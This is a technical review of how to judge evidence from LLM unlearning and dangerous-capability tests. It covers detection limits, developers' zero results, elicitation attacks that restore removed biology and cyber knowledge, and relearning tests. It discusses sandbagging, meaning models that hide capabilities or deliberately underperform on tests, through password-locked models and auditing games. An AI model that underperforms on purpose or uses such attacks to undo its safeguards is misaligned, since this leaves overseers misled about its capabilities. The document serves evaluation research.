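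Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output as evidence about whether a model has a given rate of harm or half that rate. With 520 prompts and a given rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs. If the claim is instead that no prompt brings out a capability, one success that other testers can reproduce refutes it, unless the procedure also gives false alarms.

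The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur calculates that the regulator would then need 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% rate of harm from half that rate, 9,204 if the rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

All of these figures are valid only if q₁ applies to the model under test. Kaur notes that it may not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and unlearning creates the same problem. The untreated Llama-3.1-8B would be a good positive control for the WMDP biology questions, but a q₁ measured on it would greatly overstate the test's power to find knowledge in the version treated with Adaptive RMU. If unlearning has lowered a knowledgeable model's success rate to that of a blank, κ is zero and running more trials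 will not reveal the knowledge.

### Zeros that developers have reported

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) audits how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. It covers one claim from each of eight developers, in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the claims give a count. They concern tests of ordinary models for dangerous capabilities, but a developer reporting the results of unlearning would face the same problems. The last column applies the exact formula behind the rule of three.

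| Developer and model | Result | What counts as one trial | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One attempt at a single task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures | 26% of attempts at this task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One reverse-engineering challenge, with 30 attempts | 53% of similar challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% of similar challenges |

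The OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at one task, so more attempts would tighten the bound for that task but provide no information about others. Anthropic's result comes from many attempts at very few tasks. Counting four challenges with 30 attempts each as 120 trials would lower the bound from 53% to 2.5%, but this is pseudoreplication, because a model that lacks the skill for a challenge will probably fail all 30 attempts. Even the bounds in the table assume that the challenges are a random sample of similar ones, and test designers rarely choose them that way.

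Four other claims, from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, give no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of defects related to self-harm for its Phi-4-Mini model. Readers cannot calculate a bound without the number of trials, and without a rounding rule, 0% may not mean zero failures, since one failure in 250 also rounds to 0%. Singh found no suitable document from the eighth developer, Mistral. The audit selected claims by a fixed rule, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such omissions are, and the developers may give denominators elsewhere.

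Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by frontier developers and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on one another. An older example shows why this information matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses. The card did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the per-response rate matters most to them, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

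*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) handles a zero more carefully. The researchers re-ran programs written by AI coding agents under an offline restriction to see whether any would lose its original verdict, and none did. For one group of programs, they put the rate of rejection below 4.95% if the programs are independent of one another. If only the 25 tasks behind those programs are independent, the bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. They could not evaluate 13 of the programs they had drawn, and counting all 13 as rejections raises the bound on the rate per program to 27.17%. Runs that crash or end early pose the same problem in a removal test, because some of the runs a tester leaves out may be successes.

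## Elicitation as part of the measuring instrument

More questions and more attempts lower a detection limit only if the test draws out what the model knows. Testers call this elicitation, and it can have a very large effect on a score. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, released in August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) applied an unlearning method called OrthoGrad to Llama-3-8B. The treated model scored 27.4% on the WMDP biology questions when asked directly, and 24.7% under each of two automated attacks that need no access to the weights. A third attack, which used the weights to optimise a prompt, raised the score to 62.5%, not far below the untreated model's 69.1%.

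The argument for counting elicitation as part of the instrument has four steps:

1. A score depends on how much the model knows and on how much of that knowledge the test draws out.
2. If the test draws out a smaller share, the model must know more before it scores above the limit of blank. Weak elicitation therefore raises the limit of detection.
3. A low score does not reveal how large the share was.
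4. A clean result therefore rules out only the amounts of knowledge that the same effort would have brought to light.

With full elicitation, the 868-question test in the earlier worked example could detect a model that knew as little as 6.6% of the items. If the test elicits only a fraction e of what a model knows, the detection limit rises to 6.6%/e, which is 13% when e is one half and 33% when e is one fifth. When e is below 6.6%, the test may fail to distinguish a model that knows every answer from one that knows none.

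The OrthoGrad model comes close to this extreme. After correction for guessing, it showed knowledge of about 3% of the items when asked directly and about 50% with the optimised prompt, so direct questions drew out roughly a fifteenth as much. At that rate, the full set of 1,273 questions, asked directly, would reliably detect only a model that knew at least about 85% of the answers. This assumes that the optimised prompt supplied no knowledge itself, which is not always true.

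A tester can act at the third step. They can't determine the share from the score alone, but they can estimate it on another model whose knowledge is already known.

### Methods and what they cost

Elicitation methods differ in what the tester changes and in what access and example questions the tester needs. The budgets below come from O'Brien and colleagues' tests, an attack described in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team looked for capabilities that another team had hidden.

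| Method | What the tester changes | Budget in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | Whether the model sees options, and whether it answers with a letter or in words | One more run of the exam per format |
| Worked examples | The text before the question, which now contains other questions with their answers | 16 examples |
| Optimised prompt | A string of text that a program adjusts until the answers improve | 100 tokens, fitted on fewer than ten questions |
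| Perturbed activations | The model's intermediate values, while the question stays the same | 64 rounds of adjustment, fitted on 32 questions |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The weights | 1 to 16 correct answers |

Anyone with access to a chatbot can use the first two methods. The other three usually require access to the model's weights, though some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The elicitation budget should also include staff time. Taylor and colleagues gave their testers 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and another 80 with permission. Longer fine-tuning on the removed subject can reteach it to the model, so those results need a different interpretation.

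### Stronger elicitation on unlearned models

Diamant and colleagues extended WMDP into a stress test, WMDP++, which adds the three attacks, prompts with worked examples, and 100 harmless questions per subject that are closely related to the hazardous material. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B. The ELM method trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

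| Method | Direct questions | Best of three attacks | Near-boundary questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | Not tested | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 53.8% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 53.9% |

The scores for RMU and SimNPO are about a point apart on direct questions but 32 points apart under attack. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU erases knowledge more robustly. But the RMU model also lost 20 points on MMLU and did no better than guessing on the near-boundary questions, so it may be too damaged to answer biology questions. Their results for Zephyr-7B are better evidence for RMU. After RMU, Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score and reached only 36.4% under attack, although its near-boundary score still fell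 from 98% to 47%.

The near-boundary questions are a useful but rough test for this kind of damage. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity half. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, which suggests that they are easier than the intended expert level. With 100 questions, a score near 50% also has a standard error of five percentage points.

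With worked examples, most of the treated models still scored about 25%. When the examples were near-boundary questions, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama each answered 314 of the 1,273 questions correctly (24.67%). The models that had collapsed under gradient ascent and gradient difference also got exactly 314 right, probably by choosing the same letter every time. The examples may therefore have disrupted how the RMU and SimNPO models answer, in which case their scores provide no evidence about what they know.

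By contrast, the score of Zephyr-7B treated with ELM rose from 26.6% to 39.7% when the examples were other hazardous questions, to 47.1% when they were near-boundary questions, and to 55.8% when they came from ordinary school and college biology. A few ordinary biology questions can't teach a model hundreds of answers about pathogens, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights. The 55.8% is also higher than the 54.1% that the paper reports as this model's worst case, which counts only the three attacks. Giving the model examples therefore raised its score more than any of those attacks did, with the least effort of any method listed.

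### Elicitation also raises the blank

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, which are the closest thing to a true blank for hazardous biology, running each attack three times. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, but above unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking. With optimised prompts, the filtered models instead scored lower on average than the circuit-broken ones. Filtering resisted the attacks best on the cloze test, which gives the model no answer options.

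In their activation attacks, O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the activations at five layers, adjusting the perturbation until the model did well on the 32 sample questions, and then tested it on other questions. The attacks were surprisingly effective on questions with lettered answer choices but did not work on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams that might work in any subject.

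That explanation is plausible. Thirty-two questions contain very little biology, but they may be enough to strengthen a preference for long options, which are right unusually often on this exam. Another possibility is that the cloze perturbation may have been harder to fit, since the researchers fitted a separate one for each format. If a perturbation fitted on history questions raised the biology score as much, exam technique would be the likely cause.

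Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the activation attacks, but this does not show that the attacks had been drawing out hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking also stops models from answering biology questions when they are given a passage containing the answer, so it could just as well stop them from using clues in the answer options.

A tester who attacks an unlearned model has to attack the blank, here a strongly filtered model, in the same way. Suppose an attack raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 44%. This is a clear detection compared with the filtered model's 34.7% without the attack, but the detection disappears if the same attack raises the filtered model to 45%. Stronger elicitation lowers the detection limit only when it widens the gap between models with the knowledge and models without it, which is what Kaur's κ measures.

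Prompts can also carry answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 1,500 bits, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* calculates that 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions. To test this, the researchers trained a copy of a small Llama model on the questions themselves, then used seven of them to optimise a prompt on that copy. The same prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

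The experiment shows that an optimised prompt can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. It doesn't settle how much of the 14-point gain came from new information in the prompt, since the prompt may also have helped the model use biology it already knew. In attacks on unlearned models, the prompt may carry answers from the original model, because the attack favours prompts that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's.

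Some prompts leak the answer much more plainly. Diamant and colleagues abandoned an attack in which a second language model writes the prompts, because the introductions it wrote gave hints. In one, the model wrote that whooping cough bacteria escape vaccines by changing their surface proteins, just before a question on how they escape vaccines.

Choosing the best of many prompts raises the blank's score by luck. If a tester tries 16 prompts on a blank and each has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit of blank, at least one will exceed it 56% of the time, assuming independent results. To keep the chance that any prompt exceeds the limit at 5%, the tester would have to raise the limit for 868 questions from 27.4% to about 29.0%. Alternatively, the tester can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

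### Models with a hidden capability as positive controls

To estimate how much an elicitation method finds, a tester needs a model that has knowledge it does not normally show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows how much there is to find, and testers then try to reach that score without the password. The research partly responds to the worry that a model might one day deliberately underperform on tests.

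For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance usually stayed well below the level reached with the password, regardless of how many were used. A tester who can't produce expert answers may therefore fail to draw out expert knowledge.

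In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden capabilities harder to recover by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models, which changes their activations as well as their answers. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried newer methods on both kinds of model. Their own method looks for attention heads, the units that move information between words, whose activity becomes less coordinated when the capability is hidden. It then retrains only those heads on a few correct answers. The table shows accuracy without the password for a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions.

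| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first words of the reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Retraining selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

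No method is best in every column. Five worked examples did very well on the locked base model but less than half as well on the circuit-broken one, while fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken model. A recovery rate therefore applies only to capabilities hidden in a similar way. For a model treated with RMU, which also scrambles activations, the circuit-broken columns are probably the better guide. A tester who validated worked examples only on password-locked models would be far too confident in them.

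A larger budget can also make the result more repeatable. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform, which lowered its WMDP score to about 30%. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers from MMLU, five times with four answers and five times with sixteen. The WMDP scores averaged 54.8% with four answers and 64.1% with sixteen, and the standard deviation fell from 14.5 points to 0.9. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one in twenty runs with four answers would end below 31%, almost where the model started, and a tester who did only one run could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

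Two of the five models in Taylor and colleagues' exercise had hidden capabilities, and the testers did not know which. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and found no reliable difference between those two models and the rest. One of the two improved less under prompting than some models without hidden capabilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of both, although the researchers showed this for one of them only after the exercise.

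The same training raised one harmless model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a gain of that size can't count as a detection. The training also overshot for one of the two models, which gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges after training but only 13 points when given its password. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues give no detection rate, and two successes out of two would be compatible with a true rate as low as 22%.

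Models trained to hide a capability may also be too easy a test for elicitation methods. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch to hide a skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it in later fine-tuning. Their locked models were also specially trained in the hidden task, so the skill may have been easier to recover than ordinary leftover knowledge would be. A high recovery rate on such models is best treated as an upper estimate of what the method would find after unlearning.

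### Whether elicitation has an upper end

A sceptic can object that elicitation can never show that a capability is absent, because there is always another prompt to try. Greenblatt and colleagues accept much of this. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they note that a prompt nobody has found yet might do so. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

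The objection refutes the claim that no prompt at all will work, but extra effort on prompting is informative only up to a point. Greenblatt and colleagues call a prompt reasonable only if it does not itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but could not include a French dictionary. As prompts grow longer and better optimised, they can contain more of the answers, and eventually they may help a blank as much as any other model. Past that point, a higher score is not evidence of what the weights contain.

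A developer can also limit the claim to an attacker with stated amounts of access, example questions, computing and staff time. The tests behind such a claim can include a safety margin, as when engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. Che and colleagues apply this idea to unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of attack that alter activations or weights. For the best version of each method, the strongest attack on activations or weights raised the WMDP biology score more than any prompt attack did. With representation rerouting, for instance, the score was 26% on direct questions, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best attack on activations or weights.

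If the weights stay private, testing with access to them can provide a safety margin against prompts that nobody has invented yet. The margin may be larger than necessary, since some of the attacks that used the weights trained the models on biology papers and could have taught them answers. It has also only been observed with five known prompt attacks standing in for unknown ones. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. A new attack is therefore more likely to resemble an old one, but surviving these eleven is much weaker evidence than surviving eleven unrelated attacks would be.

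One tester's failure doesn't show that every attacker with the same budget would fail, since some are more skilled. Positive controls are the best available answer to this objection, because they show what this tester can find with this budget. A developer could report, for example, that testers with the weights, 32 sample questions and 240 hours of work recovered most of the knowledge hidden in a circuit-broken model, but could not raise the unlearned model's score above that of a blank given the same treatment. Another team can refute the second half of that claim by doing better within the same budget. The claim also needs a date, because attack methods improve.

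## Recovering facts that were not taught again

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the removed subject often restores correct answers, as Li and colleagues found with their cybersecurity texts. The model may have kept the facts, or it may have learned them again during fine-tuning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a small set of loosely related texts can reverse unlearning, which makes it more likely that the model kept the facts. But even loosely related texts may contain some of the answers.

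Deeb and Roger separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. Suppose a model has unlearned when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and when the game Pac-Man came out (1980). Training it on the Spanish date can't teach it the date of Pac-Man. If the model then recalls many such untaught dates, they must have stayed in its weights.

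### Retraining on T and testing on V

The test has five steps:

1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another.
2. The tester splits them at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
3. The developer applies the unlearning method to both sets.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
5. The tester measures the model's accuracy on V.

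The test assumes that an unlearning method that only hides facts will hide them all in much the same way. Retraining on T should then undo the hiding for all of them, including the facts in V. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post by Roger about the work, explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts.

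| Set | Contents | Where the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions sorted into ten groups of subjects, with four groups for T and one for V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random names paired with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

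In each case T held 628 questions and V held 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the tests used four-option questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

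recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the exam format may raise its score too. For the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, the model still did well on Years after retraining. They also tested the treated Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped.

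The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 64%, a model that has lost every fact and guesses among four options would score about 25%, which is still a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 56%, which keeps about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge had survived, but a tester who treats the rate as the share of knowledge that remains will overestimate that share, especially when the rate is low.

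### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The results for Random Birthdays were quite different. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, which means almost nothing had come back in those two cases. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays until it scored 98%. If the original model did about as well here, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 26%.

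Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the change easy for unlearning to reverse. If they are right, a developer who tests an unlearning method on facts taught by fine-tuning would overestimate how well it removes facts learned in pretraining. The stage of training may not fully explain the difference, because an invented person's birthday is also unconnected to anything else the model knows. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 28,600 facts from the database Wikidata to study the question, and also found that pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge respond differently to unlearning.

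This complicates tests that use invented facts, such as the author biographies in TOFU, because a model usually learns those facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers also test their methods on knowledge from pretraining.

### Whether T gives away answers in V

If the facts in T help a model work out those in V, its score on V could rise even if nothing was hidden. To check for this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its highest score was 31.2%, slightly above the 30.7% limit of blank for a single test of 157 four-option questions. However, the best of several runs will often exceed that limit by luck.

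In an earlier version of the experiment, a small flaw in the data changed the result. A few names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T seemed to recover the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the information unlearned through gradient difference or training on wrong answers no longer came back. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since the repeated names had conflicting dates.

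The three sets of pretrained facts have no such control, because a model with no knowledge of the 20th century would be hard to find. Some leakage between questions is likely. For example, if T includes the death of the Spanish dictator Franco in 1975, a model can infer when Juan Carlos became king. Deeb and Roger pruned WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 to reduce this problem. Most of the questions they discarded probably would not have caused leakage.

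Even with shared facts removed, T and V still share shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option, and 628 practice questions may be enough to teach a model to use them. Choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model with no knowledge of biology could reach a recovery rate of 72% if the original model scored 64%. Such shortcuts can't explain the similar results on Years, where every option is a single year. Still, anyone who uses WMDP for this test should also retrain a filtered model, such as one from *Deep Ignorance*, on T and measure how much its score on V rises.

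### Whether recovery spreads from T to V

The opposite error occurs when the facts in V are still in the weights but retraining on T does not recover them. To test for this, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. They also trained the model to retain the birthdays of other invented people, so that it would hide specific people's birthdays instead of refusing all questions about birthdays.

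Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. After a correction for guessing, the test recovered about 80% of what the model had originally learned. Since the test can find hidden birthdays, the ones it did not recover after gradient difference in the ordinary Random Birthdays experiment are more likely to have been removed. Deeb and Roger caution that knowledge hidden by ordinary unlearning may behave differently from knowledge hidden in this artificial way.

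Experiments with very small networks suggest that erased facts return because later fine-tuning mostly undoes the erasure. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one logical clause from a network and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses. The erased clause became identifiable again, and nearly all of the change in the weights during fine-tuning ran directly opposite to the change that had erased it.

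Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. Some newer methods are designed to weaken the link between T and V. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), for instance, describes unlearning material in stages so that relearning one part does not restore the rest. A model treated this way could score badly on V and still contain every fact in V.

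### Training on retained data only

A tester can also fine-tune the model on material it was supposed to keep, leaving out the removed facts. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how removed knowledge can return in small image classifiers after training on seemingly unrelated examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this recovery in language models to similar sentence structure in the fine-tuning text and the removed material. By that paper's definition, a model retrained without the removed facts should not recover them.

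In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied this attack to small Llama models that had learned TOFU's biographies and then unlearned a tenth of them. Their measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. It is 1 if the model needs none of the answer and close to 0 if it needs nearly all. The blank was a model that had learned only the other biographies.

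After gradient ascent, a one-billion-parameter model could not answer questions about either the forgotten or the retained authors. One pass of training on the retained biographies then raised its extraction strength on the forgotten ones from 0.033 to 0.392. The blank reached only 0.059 after the same training, so the forgotten facts must have survived gradient ascent.

A failure to recover these facts is much weaker evidence than a success. For a three-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, training on retained biographies raised extraction strength only from 0.034 to 0.058, slightly below the blank's 0.064. But when Chen and colleagues included the forgotten biographies in the training, one pass raised it to 0.810, while the blank reached 0.075. The model had almost certainly kept a great deal that training on the retained biographies alone did not recover.

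This is probably because fine-tuning barely changes weights that the training text does not activate. If an unlearning method changes weights that respond mainly to the forgotten subject, training on other subjects leaves those changes in place. Retraining on T is a stronger test because T contains facts that the method tried to remove. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that JensUn++ survives training on retained data, but results of this kind are fairly weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

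A recovery test also requires a model that still works. In *DurableUn* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 unrelated examples. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 2.8% to 43.6% with unlearning by gradient ascent, but fell from 4.0% to zero with the paper's own method. However, at the settings used for that method, accuracy on retained material was only 4.5%, so recovery may have failed simply because the model could no longer answer questions about anything.

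### Settings that decide the outcome

Fine-tuning requires many choices, and a poor one can make every unlearning method look robust. Chen and colleagues varied the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the learning rate (which scales those changes). The table gives extraction strength for the one-billion-parameter model after one pass through both the forgotten and the retained biographies. FRP, their own unlearning method, sets to zero a small share of weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text.

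| Optimiser and learning rate | Blank | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

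Plain gradient descent recovered almost nothing for any method. Adagrad at the same learning rate raised the RMU model's score from 0.035 to 0.597, so a tester who used only plain gradient descent could have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed the biographies. Adagrad and AdamW adjust the step size separately for each weight, so the same learning rate can produce much larger changes than under plain gradient descent. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001 changed the weights so much that it damaged all four models, including the blank. Chen and colleagues therefore disregard any setting at which no model recovers much.

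The training data for these attacks included the forgotten biographies, so some of the gains may be new learning. The blank model's gain is a measure of how much a model can learn in one pass. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the blank model gained only 0.008, while the RMU model gained 0.426.

Settings matter in the same way when the tester trains only on T. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, with up to six passes through T, and reported the best result. They recovered the most when they trained on the question and the full answer as well as the answer's letter. They also tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they searched a wider range of learning rates and numbers of passes, its accuracy on V matched that of the original model after fine-tuning.

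### Newer methods from the same starting score

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues used the split into T and V to test older and newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each method by the average probability that the model assigned to the correct option. MLP breaking trains some of the model's layers to produce outputs unlike their original ones. CIR filters out weight changes that would affect many kinds of text. MCU, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, directs unlearning away from activation patterns that many texts share.

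| Method | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Biology, before | Biology, after | Years, before | Years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

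The untreated model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years. The older methods again left much of the knowledge recoverable, but the combination with CIR and MCU produced final scores close to guessing and lowered MMLU by at most 1.3 points. Deeb and Roger's finding of at least 88% recovery therefore no longer holds for every method.

After gradient ascent and retraining, the model scored five points higher in biology than the untreated model. Retraining on T may have taught it something useful for the exam, or the difference may be noise. Retraining the untreated model and a blank on T would help to show which, but Xiao and colleagues report neither.

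The methods start from different scores, which complicates comparing their gains. MLP breaking with CIR gained 17 points on the cybersecurity questions, but it started at 20.2%, so almost five of those points could reflect only a return to the 25% expected from guessing. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each pass of unlearning, attacked every copy, and compared copies with nearly equal scores before the attack. On cybersecurity, scores rose from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. On biology, they rose from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU and from 22.8% to 25.4% with it.

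The comparison is fairer, but V is very small. It contains one fifth of the questions, or about 41 of the 203 on cybersecurity and 29 of the 144 on biology. If answers were marked right or wrong and the blank guessed, the limits of detection would be roughly 32% of the cybersecurity items and 38% of the biology items. Averaging probabilities removes some of the noise from guessing, but the result still depends heavily on which questions fall into V. MCU's advantage is more credible because Xiao and colleagues also saw it in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

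It is less clear that MCU removes the information. Xiao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods mainly change a few activation patterns shared by many texts, and that retraining on T often reverses more than 90% of that change. This helps explain why facts in V usually come back. MCU instead changes patterns specific to individual texts, which retraining on T can't easily restore. This is close to the case in which Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss hidden facts.

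Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. The model treated with MCU still scored only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology, while a model treated with gradient ascent returned almost to its original scores. The developer can easily run this attack because it has the original model, which few outsiders would have. Like ordinary retraining on T, though, the attack may not recover facts that are hidden separately from one another.

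### What a valid negative requires

A failure to recover V is evidence of removal only if the test would have recovered hidden facts. The tester therefore needs a positive control, which is a model that has hidden facts, such as Deeb and Roger's model with frozen layers. Ideally, the control hides them in the same way as the method under test. An untreated model is not enough. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers taught a model a secret, edited the model to suppress it and then fine-tuned it on other text for 50 steps. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% in the edited model and below 2% in a randomly initialised one, but was almost 100% in the unedited model. A classifier could still read the secret from the edited model's activations. The unedited model had never hidden the secret, so it couldn't show whether the fine-tuning would uncover a hidden secret.

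The tester should retrain the blank on T in the same way as the unlearned model, and the blank's score on V should stay near its starting level. If it rises, T is either revealing answers to V or teaching the model how to handle the test questions. The tester should also try several optimisers, learning rates and training lengths on all the models, including at least one combination that recovers the facts from the positive control without damaging that model. As with a search over many prompts, the tester then has to correct for the chance that the best score was partly luck.

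V also has to be large enough. With 157 questions and a blank that guesses, the limit of detection is about 16% of the items, even if retraining on T uncovers everything. In Deeb and Roger's design, unlearning covers all five parts of the data at once, so a tester can retrain five separate copies of the unlearned model, leaving out a different part each time, and combine the results. Each of the 785 questions is then tested once without being taught again. This lowers the limit to about 7% if the errors are roughly independent, but it requires five retraining runs for every setting.

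## The cost of relearning compared with learning for the first time

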